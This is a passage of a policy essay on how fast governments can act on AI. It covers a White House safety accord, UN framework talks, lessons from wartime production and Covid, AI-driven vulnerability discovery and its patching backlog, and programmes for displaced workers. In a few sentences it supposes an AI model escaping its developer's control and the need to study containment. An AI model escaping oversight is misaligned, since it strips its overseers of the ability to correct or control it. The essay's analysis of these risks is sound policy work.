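Governments can act faster when they do not need a legislature. President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT. President Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and its entry in the legal database AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. A president can issue or withdraw such an order in a day, so companies have little reason to make long-term plans around it.

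Trump's administration has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements. The blog post *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the administration and four companies reviewed a framework that lets the companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei called for slower AI development, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, and referred vaguely to future laws.

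The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company has to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent board committee should aim to meet by then to review compliance.

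If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from signing to working controls in about four months, a step that took the EU years. But unlike the EU's rules, the accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies will also write the minimum standards themselves. As with the Paris Agreement, governments and companies could agree quickly because they left the hardest questions open. Even four months is long for the industry, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released new leading models in November, between the signing and the first deadline.

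The United Nations has gathered evidence on AI about as quickly as it did on climate. Its climate panel produced its first report about two years after it was created. Member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI. The panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

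On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to begin discussions on a common framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). He wanted member states to develop it within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that AI was reshaping economies, societies and security faster than institutions could adapt (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

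A year would be quick compared with the 1992 climate convention, which took seventeen months to negotiate and almost two more years to enter into force, even though it contained no binding limits. A non-binding framework could avoid the wait for ratification, and governments have some existing texts to build on. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024, although the convention gives countries wide discretion over how to apply it to private companies. In November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories of the Paris Call for AI Security. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so somebody else will have to carry the proposal through.

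### Where climate is a poor guide to AI

The physical part of the delay would probably be shorter for AI than for climate policy. A company can withdraw or change a model on its own servers in a day, although nobody can recall the copies of an openly released model. AI is also more like CFCs than carbon dioxide because so few companies build the most capable models.

In other respects, AI may be harder to control than carbon emissions. Carbon dioxide is a waste product, and people are glad to have the same electricity without it. Solar panels made climate rules easier to accept by supplying that electricity more cheaply. AI companies, however, sell capability, which is also the source of much of the danger. Safer AI may become a better product too, if customers want reliable systems, but a company could still gain by releasing a more capable and less cautious model than its rivals.

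Climate negotiators also knew what they were limiting. A government can estimate its emissions from the fuel its people burn, and a tonne of carbon dioxide has about the same effect on the climate in 2026 as it did in 1992. So although the Kyoto Protocol was late and incomplete, it still limited the right gases. AI has no comparable unit, as the argument over pretraining loss showed. A threshold written for this year's models may be irrelevant to next year's, so a slow treaty on AI could be out of date by the time it took effect.

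The harm from delay is also easier to estimate for climate change than for AI. Scientists usually estimate that a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so one more year of emissions at the 2026 rate adds roughly 0.02°C. Nobody can put a similar figure on a year's delay in regulating AI. The delay might do no harm, or a system like the swarm Amodei fears might do damage that year that no later rule could repair. This uncertainty makes it harder to persuade legislators to act early, though it may also be a reason to do so.

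## Whether emergencies and preparation shorten the delay

Governments acted slowly on climate change partly because the harm built up over decades. They have sometimes moved far faster when a danger was sudden and obvious, so their usual delays may be a poor guide to how they would handle an AI emergency. The best-known examples are American industry in the Second World War and the response to Covid-19. In both cases people did in months what normally takes years, but much of what they relied on existed before the emergency began.

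### American industry from 1941 to 1943

American companies built about 3.8 million cars in 1941. In January 1942, a month after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, President Franklin Roosevelt set up the War Production Board, which could tell companies what to make. Civilian car production stopped in February, and the car companies switched to tanks, guns and aircraft engines. American factories delivered about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. Defence spending rose from under 2 percent of national output in the 1940 budget year to about 36 percent in 1943. Spending went from 10 to 90 percent of its wartime peak in a little over two years, which is quicker than the fast AI transition.

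The conversion had begun before Pearl Harbor. Britain and France had been ordering American planes since 1938, and in 1940 a new government corporation started building factories to lease to manufacturers. But voluntary conversion was slow. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in car factories to build 500 planes a day, but the car companies resisted because they were selling plenty of cars. They gave up civilian production only when the government made them all stop at once, which meant none lost customers to a rival.

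Orders and money could not speed up everything. Ford began building a bomber factory at Willow Run, Michigan, in the spring of 1941 and aimed to make a plane an hour. By the end of 1942 it had finished only 56. Ford had to hire and train tens of thousands of workers, many of whom could not find housing nearby, while the army kept changing the design. The factory reached a plane an hour in 1944, three years after construction started.

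American shipyards became much faster with practice during the Second World War. The first Liberty ship, a simple cargo vessel, took 244 days to build in 1941, and by 1943 the average was about six weeks. But these gains came from making one product over and over. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that productivity across American manufacturing fell during the war, as firms switched to goods they had never made before.

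### The pandemic response of 2020

Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Moderna gave a volunteer its vaccine on 16 March, and British regulators authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 2 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, for mumps in the 1960s.

The eleven months leave out most of the research. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published a way to stop messenger RNA, the molecule in both vaccines, from causing harmful inflammation. Researchers had also learned from work on MERS, a related virus, how to keep the vaccine's key protein in the right shape. The American government then paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The final trials still took about four months, because researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the virus. Pfizer's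 final analysis rested on 170 cases among some 44,000 people, and in a milder epidemic, reaching that number would have taken longer. Distribution took even longer in low-income countries, where fewer than one in ten people had received a dose by the end of 2021.

Congress also moved quickly. President Trump signed a relief law worth about $2.2 trillion on 27 March 2020, two weeks after declaring a national emergency. In mid-April, the tax authority began sending payments to people whose bank details it already had.

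State unemployment offices did much worse. New claims rose from about 280,000 in the week ending 14 March to about 6 million two weeks later. Websites crashed, and many people waited months for money. New Jersey's system ran on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew it. Congress had given every claimant the same extra $600 a week, largely because many states' computers could not calculate a payment based on a share of each person's former wages.

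A fast AI transition that displaced 20 percent of American workers would displace about 240,000 people a week at its peak, on top of ordinary job losses. Roughly as many people file new unemployment claims in an ordinary week, so benefit offices would face far less pressure than in 2020. But most people laid off in spring 2020 were waiting for their workplaces to reopen, while workers displaced by AI would need new occupations, which benefit payments cannot provide.

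Office workers adjusted to the pandemic almost at once. Americans did about 7 percent of their paid workdays at home in 2019 and about 60 percent in May 2020, according to the economists Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. By 2023 the share had fallen to about 28 percent. Laptops, broadband and video calls had been spreading for two decades, and the pandemic forced people to use the tools they already had. Slow adoption of AI could also speed up suddenly. Most firms already have access to AI, and a shock such as a recession or a sudden labour shortage could push many of them to reorganise around it at the same time.

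### What made the speed possible

In each emergency, almost everyone recognised the same danger within a few days. This agreement prevented the kind of dispute that had held up climate policy for years. It also made people accept orders they would normally have fought, such as the ban on making cars.

The usual limits on spending also disappeared. The federal deficit reached about 30 percent of national output in 1943 and 15 percent in 2020. This let the government pay for factories and vaccine doses that might prove useless, a risk private companies would not have taken on that scale.

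Governments suspended rules that slowed people down. From December 1941, the US military could sign contracts without competitive bids. In March 2020, Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, relaxed its limits on remote appointments. Medicare patients had 840,000 remote appointments in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2020.

Money and authority worked best where an organisation already had the right staff and records. The tax authority could pay people because it already had their tax records, while the unemployment offices had the same legal backing but were held back by old software. A new AI regulator founded during a crisis would lack both records and experienced staff, however much money a legislature gave it.

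An AI emergency might lack some of these advantages. A large cyberattack could unite people as Pearl Harbor did, but gradual job losses involve no single event like that. And if nobody had already studied how to contain a dangerous AI system, researchers would have no earlier work to finish quickly.

### What it cost

Much of the money went to waste. During the war, the US Army spent more than $130 million on an oil pipeline and refinery in north-western Canada that operated for about a year. In the pandemic, Congress let self-employed people certify for themselves that they qualified for unemployment benefits, so that they would get the money sooner. Fraudsters used stolen identities to claim benefits. Government auditors later estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion was lost to fraud, or 11 to 15 percent of all unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic.

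Other mistakes killed people or caused delays. Welders built the Liberty ships quickly from prefabricated sections, but the steel could turn brittle in cold water, and three of the 2,710 ships broke in half without warning. In early 2020, the American health authorities sent out a faulty coronavirus test. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but the emergency declaration meant they first needed special permission. Regulators relaxed this requirement only at the end of February, so the emergency rule delayed these laboratories by several weeks.

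Emergency powers can also do lasting harm. From 1942 the American government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them citizens, and it closed the last camp in 1946. A public health order from March 2020 let American border officials expel migrants without hearing their asylum claims, and it stayed in force until May 2023. Singapore's government said it would use contact-tracing data only to trace infections, then admitted in January 2021 that the police could use the data in criminal investigations.

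A government can stop a payment or recover some of the money, but it cannot give people back the years they spent in a camp. Emergency AI laws could contain similar mistakes. For example, a government that gained access to everyone's conversations with AI systems to find one attacker might well keep that access afterwards.

### Preparing before the harm

Preparation can avoid some of these problems because it gives people time to test a measure and argue about it. Bernardi and colleagues organise preparation around the steps by which AI causes harm: someone develops a capability, it becomes available, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation can interrupt any of the last three steps, through interventions they call avoidance, defence and remedy respectively.

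One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to a foreign state:

| Intervention | What it reduces | What the manufacturer or government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Attempts to misuse AI | Make staff names and contact details harder to find; punish offenders so that others expect to be caught |
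| Defence | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Train staff to spot such emails; let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Remedy | The damage after a theft | Keep false documents among the real ones; discourage staff who know how to use the designs from working for the foreign state |

These measures don't require control over the AI model, so they also work against models whose makers have added no safeguards. They can also back one another up. If one employee in a hundred still falls for the email after training, the approval rule may stop the thief, and the false documents may spoil the theft.

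Societies have adapted to dangerous technology in this way before, though slowly. Cars had been common for decades when road deaths began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall partly to speed limits, safety campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI leaves less time for such learning, and that some harms become harder to repair once they have started. Mass unemployment, for example, could make a country too unstable to agree on help for the unemployed.

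They describe adaptation as a cycle of identifying risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out while measuring whether they work. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep this cycle going. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* proposes indicators for measuring that capacity. The indicators cover a society's vulnerability to AI risks, its "resilience capital" (roughly, the resources it can draw on) and its potential to transform itself. A developer could then judge a model's risks by where people will use it as well as by what it can do. For example, the same hacking ability is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals have no backup systems.

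Such scores need testing against real events. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first and Britain second for pandemic preparedness. Both then had higher death rates from Covid-19 than many countries ranked far below them. The index counted laboratories, plans and laws, but these poorly predicted how well leaders would use them or whether the public would trust them. Indicators of preparedness for AI could mislead in the same way unless they include exercises in which institutions must respond.

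### How long an adaptation buffer lasts

Defenders may get some warning, because a dangerous ability usually appears first in a few expensive models. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before the ability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. During this time, people know roughly what criminals and terrorists will soon be able to do, and can prepare. Power companies could change their security practices, and governments could stockpile protective equipment and have suppliers of synthetic DNA screen their orders. Toner offers these measures as examples and leaves the choice to specialists.

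Falling costs end the buffer. Bernardi and colleagues note that the computing to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. At this pace, a capability that required a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later. Toner therefore separates limits on the most advanced models, which only a few companies can build, from limits on a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. Limits on a fixed ability have to cover more people every year.

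Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year, until anyone with a large plot of land became a suspect because soil contains traces of the metal. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation. They add that enforcement was possible partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

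Releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can end the buffer in a single day because attackers no longer need to train their own. Small teams can cheaply remove the model's safeguards, and its developer cannot take the copies back. A leak has the same effect. Meta's first Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to approved researchers.

Toner suggests lengthening the buffer at both ends. Developers can keep new models private for a while and release open equivalents months or years later. They can also forecast dangerous abilities sooner, for instance by testing how much a model helps people with no training in biology, so that preparation starts before the ability fully exists. Unlike delaying release, forecasting takes nothing away from legitimate users, but it helps only if somebody acts on it.

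Toner doubts that this would be enough if AI advanced very fast. Several new threats might arrive together, along with economic and political turmoil. A new technique could also make models that are already public much more dangerous, with no buffer. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. A buffer offers little protection from a model that escapes its developer's control, because that danger begins as soon as the first copy exists.

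### Software security in 2026

Software security is a current test of this idea. AI models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Both attackers and defenders can use this ability. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model to look for weaknesses in important software. This gave defenders part of the buffer that Toner describes.

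The discovery of software flaws sped up greatly in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites 97,664 flaws recorded that year by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI. Many of these flaws existed before anyone found them, so the higher count does not mean that software has become twice as dangerous.

Microsoft's fixes sped up too. The company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in all of 2020, its previous record year (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*). It fixed another 1,093 in November, bringing the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Customers still have to install the updates, and security experts warn that the volume is straining companies' security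 teams.

Open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers, has fared worse. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what its models have found there:

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models found a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087, of which 3,225 came directly from Anthropic and may include false alarms |
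| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

VulnCheck judges the record more harshly. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers had received reports of another 4,866 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). In the two months to November, Anthropic's models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, but the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 (VulnCheck, 2026, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*).

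Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two totals differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every released fix, even when the maintainers never replied to the report. Maintainers have fixed about 4 percent of the reported flaws by VulnCheck's count and 12 percent by Anthropic's. Both figures leave out flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Many of the reports are recent. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may explain some of its sharp tone. But on either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

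The delay comes mainly from a shortage of people who can check the findings. Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step", and it now sends unchecked reports to some maintainers who ask for them. This shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already busy. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, went through 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed the problems in 80 percent of its 120 reports. Results from fifteen projects don't prove much, but they suggest that maintainers can act on a modest number of reliable reports.

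So far, attackers have exploited a small share of the flaws being found. VulnCheck finds that they still exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and that they had exploited 2 of the 442 whose discovery was credited to Anthropic. In Poireault (2026), *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, a VulnCheck researcher says that AI is for now helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Defenders can therefore do a great deal by fixing the few dangerous flaws first. Since June, the American cybersecurity agency has required federal offices to fix the most urgent flaws within three days.

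However, even if attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit grows as the total grows. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use by attackers also fell, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, so attackers may yet exploit more of the flaws published this autumn.

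Fixing a flaw can help attackers at first. Google's researchers think some attackers use AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the update fixed, and attack anyone who hasn't installed it. An AI agent found a serious flaw in software from BeyondTrust. Within four days of the flaw's publication, one group of attackers was using it, and within a week five more groups were too. Defenders who take a month to install a fix may be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw.

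### Which delays an emergency removes

An emergency mostly removes the delay in reaching agreement. In one emergency, legislators who would have argued for years passed a relief law in two weeks. Emergencies also loosen limits on spending, let officials set rules aside, and push people to use tools they already have.

Emergencies do much less to speed up work that takes time however urgent it is. Ford needed three years to bring Willow Run up to full speed, even with almost unlimited government support. In a fast transition, a similar effort that began when AI had reached 10 percent of its eventual use would not reach full strength until AI had reached 90 percent. Vaccine trials had to wait for infections, and benefit offices could not replace their computers in a month. Software maintainers today have excellent AI tools and plenty of warning, but too few people to judge what the tools find.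 More money could pay for more reviewers, though they would need time to learn the code.

Preparation can shorten these delays, because much of the slow work can be done in advance. A state can replace its benefits software before an emergency, and a laboratory can study how to contain an AI system before one escapes. Legislators can decide in advance which powers would start in an emergency and when they would end. But such work is hard to fund while nothing seems wrong. After the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a close relative of the Covid-19 virus, researchers began developing vaccines, but most of the funding ended once the disease disappeared.

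## Workforce measures that could keep pace

Governments can set up programmes in advance to help people who lose their jobs to AI. Economists know a good deal about which kinds of help work, because they have compared workers who received help with similar workers who did not. But most of the programmes they studied were small, while a fast AI transition could displace millions of people a year.

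### Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to retrain and support Americans who had lost their jobs to imports. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that for more than six years officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, because the law required strict proof that imports had caused the layoffs. Congress relaxed the rules in 1974, and in 1980 officials approved almost 700,000 workers. A year later, under President Ronald Reagan, they were approving fewer than 15 percent of applications.

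For workers who qualified, the programme later paid for up to two years of training, at about $10,000 a year, and extended their unemployment benefits. Qualifying depended partly on luck, since some investigators at the Labor Department approved far more cases than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) used these differences as a natural experiment and followed about 300,000 workers. Those who accepted the help gave up about $10,000 in pay while they trained, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without it. In the places with the highest unemployment, they were also much more likely to move to another area or change industry, which few workers hurt by the China trade shock did.

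By the tenth year, however, trained workers earned no more per year than the others. Hyman thinks their new skills had gone out of date, since the gains faded only in states where training was short.

An official 2012 evaluation was much more negative, estimating a net cost to society of $53,802 per participant. But it followed people for only four years, partly during a deep recession, and the trainees may have differed from the unemployed people it compared them with. Hyman's method is more convincing, although it mainly measures the effect on borderline cases, where the choice of investigator mattered.

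The programme's main failing was that it reached so few people. Between 2004 and 2006 it covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Many waited months or years for help. In 2010, its biggest year since 1980, it covered about 280,000. If a fast transition displaced 20 percent of American workers, about 280,000 people would lose their jobs in little more than a week at its peak.

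Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. For AI, Leibenluft recommends offering help before layoffs and making workers in high-risk occupations automatically eligible, so they don't have to prove why they lost their jobs.

### Training for a particular industry

Sector-based programmes train people for jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, reviewed four randomised evaluations of such programmes, with 6,465 participants. In the year after training, people with access to a programme earned 14 to 38 percent more than those without. Where researchers followed them for at least five years, most of the gain lasted. Three of the programmes show the range:

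| Programme | Target jobs | Length | Gain in earnings | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas | Information technology | 15 weeks | 26% in year 2 | $4,459 |
| Year Up | Technology, business and finance | 1 year, half of it an internship | 34% in year 5 | $23,135 |
| Project Quest | Health care | 1 to 3 years | 15% in year 11 | About $10,500, plus the colleges' own costs |

Participants earned more mainly because they got into better-paid occupations. The programmes tested applicants' basic skills, and their interviews probably also screened for motivation, so the results may not hold for everyone who loses a job. Most participants had low incomes and no degree, whereas many of the workers most exposed to AI are graduates.

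Later trials had mixed results. A manufacturing programme in Illinois raised earnings by 28 percent, but three health programmes with courses of six to eight months produced no detectable gain. Participants in the health programmes received little more training than the comparison groups, and trained for jobs that paid less than Project Quest's.

Such programmes would be difficult to expand quickly because they depend on staff who know local employers and can persuade them to hire unusual candidates. Extra funding can add places without ensuring that the courses are good. During the recession that began in 2007, many Americans enrolled at for-profit colleges, and Katz and colleagues cite evidence that this did little for their earnings and may have lowered them. People who get help may also take jobs that others would have got. A large French experiment with job-search assistance found that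 this happened mainly where unemployment was high, as it would be in a fast transition.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when a new job pays less than their old one. From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 or over, covering up to half the difference for two years. Someone who had earned $45,000 and took a job at $37,000 could receive $4,000 a year. The program capped total payments at $10,000, which would cover only a small part of the loss for a lawyer whose salary had fallen by $60,000.

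*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) used a sample of 76,500 workers to compare people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50, the age at which eligibility for wage insurance begins. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, so the study removed that effect using workers whose firms had failed to qualify for the programme. Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. The effect was gone after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 more than the others, who had earned roughly $69,000. Eligible workers had found work sooner, and the study found no sign that they had settled for worse jobs.

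The programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. A much larger one might not, because many subsidised workers would compete for the same jobs.

Wage insurance needs no classrooms or teachers, and American states already collect the wage records required to calculate payments, so a government could probably start it within months of passing a law. It is also a good alternative to retraining for older workers, who have fewer working years left to benefit from a course. *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) assumes, based on earlier research, that older workers complete retraining at about 60 percent of the rate of younger workers. In the paper's model, rapid automation does the most lasting damage in an ageing workforce.

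But wage insurance helps only people who find a new job. In a Canadian trial, participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks to qualify. The effects were modest, largely because many people could not find suitable work.

### Unemployment insurance that extends itself

Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. In severe recessions, Congress usually votes to extend them, but not always on time. In 2010 it let the extensions lapse for seven weeks while members argued. An automatic extension avoids such delays by taking effect when unemployment reaches a set level. The United States has had a limited version since 1970.

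A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026 would allow unemployment benefits to last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026). The bill would also set national minimum standards and cover more kinds of workers. In an ordinary year, fewer than a third of unemployed Americans receive benefits.

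In the earlier queue example, a fast transition would add almost five points to the unemployment rate in its first year, enough to trigger the extension. But even 52 weeks of benefits would run out long before most displaced workers found new jobs. A compressed transition might never trigger the extension, even if some workers searched for a long time.

Longer unemployment benefits may discourage people from taking jobs, but the effect was small when the United States extended them after 2008, to up to 99 weeks for some people. The economist Jesse Rothstein estimated that the extensions raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points in early 2011. At least half of that increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up, which is useful if the main danger is that people leave the labour force for good.

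*Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, attributes most of displaced workers' losses to lower pay in their next job. Unemployment insurance does not make up for that lower pay.

### Short-time work

Germany's Kurzarbeit scheme lets a firm with too little work cut its employees' hours instead of dismissing them. The state replaces 60 percent of their lost take-home pay, or 67 percent for parents, normally for up to a year. Because the scheme already existed, Germany could expand it quickly in the pandemic. About 6 million people, almost 18 percent of employees, were on it in April 2020.

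Short-time work helped in 2009 too, when German output fell by more than 5 percent and unemployment hardly rose. Almut Balleer and colleagues concluded that the scheme's standing rules had saved jobs at a reasonable cost, while the measures the government added during the crisis had no effect. This is a good reason to have the rules in place before a crisis.

It works less well when the lost work never returns. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais studied a similar Italian scheme, comparing firms that qualified because of their size and industry with firms that did not. The scheme cut hours per worker by about 40 percent and raised the number of people employed by about as much. Those jobs disappeared once the payments ended, and while it lasted, the scheme kept workers from moving to more productive firms.

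AI could remove tasks permanently, so short-time work alone would mostly postpone layoffs. In a fast transition, that delay could still help by spreading the layoffs over more years. Since April 2024, employees in Germany whose jobs are at risk from structural change have also been able to receive similar payments while they train for another role with the same employer.

### Schools and licences

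College courses can raise earnings substantially. When a Californian community college had more applicants than places for its nursing course, it chose students by lottery. Michel Grosz found that enrolling raised students' earnings by 44 percent. But a nursing course takes about two years, and colleges can't admit more students without more teachers and hospital placements.

Changing what young people learn takes much longer to affect the workforce. If a government needs two years to design a new four-year course, the first students will graduate after six years. If 2.5 percent of the workforce retires each year and graduates of the new course fill every vacancy, they will make up 60 percent of workers by the end of a gradual transition and 10 percent by the end of a compressed one. A fast transition would end before the first students graduated.

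Licensing rules can change much sooner. More than a fifth of American workers need a licence for their job, and many states require a hairdresser to train for at least 1,000 hours. Janna Johnson and Morris Kleiner found that people in occupations with state-specific exams were 36 percent less likely to move between states than comparable workers. In 2019 Arizona began to recognise most licences from other states, and many states followed. In spring 2020 states let out-of-state nurses start work within weeks. Such changes make it easier for qualified people to work in another state, but an accountant who wants to become an electrician still needs years of training.

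### When retraining stops working

People can retrain successfully only if employers want to hire them afterwards, and if the new work lasts long enough to repay the cost of the course. The time this takes is roughly

length of course + (fees + lost pay) ÷ yearly gain in pay

Suppose someone who could earn $30,000 a year takes a one-year course that costs $10,000 and then earns $10,000 a year more. Counting lost wages, the course takes five years from its start to pay off. A 15-week course that costs $5,000 and leads to the same gain takes less than two. In a fast transition, the longer course makes sense only if it leads to work that AI is unlikely to take over, such as nursing. For work that AI may soon do, even the shorter course might not pay off.

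It is hard to choose which jobs to train people for. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, notes that technical courses have the best record, but technical jobs also seem to be among the most exposed to AI. Per Scholas and Year Up both train people for computing jobs, so their past results may be a poor guide to future ones. Because governments cannot predict which occupations will last, Tawil recommends trying out wage insurance and short courses that people can combine with learning on the job.

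Evidence from 2012 to 2024 is more encouraging. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who took federally funded training with similar people who received only job-search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of this gain came from moving into less exposed work. However, the people who chose training may have been more determined than the others. According to an earlier summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), the positive results came mostly from the years when employers were shortest of staff.

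If there are plenty of jobs but they change quickly, wage insurance works better than long courses, because it lets people take whatever job is available and learn at work. If there are too few jobs, neither helps much, and more training mostly changes who gets the vacancies. Displaced workers would then need an income that does not depend on finding work, or the government would have to employ them. An early sign of a job shortage would be people finishing good courses and still not finding jobs.

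### Payments to everyone and shares in capital

A government could pay every adult the same amount each month or give everyone a share in a fund that owns companies. Either would reach people whom unemployment insurance doesn't cover, such as graduates who have never had a job.

The largest American trial of regular payments began in 2020, partly with money from Sam Altman. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. According to Eva Vivalt and colleagues, the larger payment lowered the share of recipients in the labour force by 2 percentage points and reduced work by about 1.3 hours a week. Recipients' other income fell by about $1,500 a year, so they kept most of the extra money.

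Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend did not reduce the share of Alaskans with jobs, though more of them worked part-time. Larger, permanent payments might discourage work more, but that would matter less if AI had left too few jobs for everyone.

Cost is a more serious problem. Paying $1,000 a month to every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of national output. The government could recover much of this by taxing people who still had good incomes. If AI raised output by a fifth, taxing half of the increase would cover the full cost. But AI might displace many workers while adding little to output, and then the money would have to come from higher taxes on everyone else.

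People who live on such payments might also lose bargaining power. Workers can strike because employers need them, while people who depend on a payment can only vote or protest if the government cuts it. Individually owned shares could be harder to take away than yearly payments from a public fund, which politicians can cut. Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend by about half in 2016. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, suggests having unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, which would give workers a reason to organise. This might preserve some bargaining power while most people still had jobs, but would be of little use if employers no longer needed workers.

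Many people also get friends, status and a daily routine from work. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the main factory closed around 1930, researchers found that unemployed people read less and dropped out of clubs, although they had far more time. Part of this harm may come from the stigma of unemployment. German surveys show that long-term unemployed people become more satisfied with their lives when they retire, even though their days hardly change. Living without a job might therefore hurt less if it became normal.

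A job guarantee would directly address the loss of routine and status. From 2020, Austrian authorities offered work to everyone in the Marienthal area who had been unemployed for at least a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes and felt more secure and more valued. But the programme was tiny, and creating useful jobs for millions of people would be much harder.

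### Which measures would arrive in time

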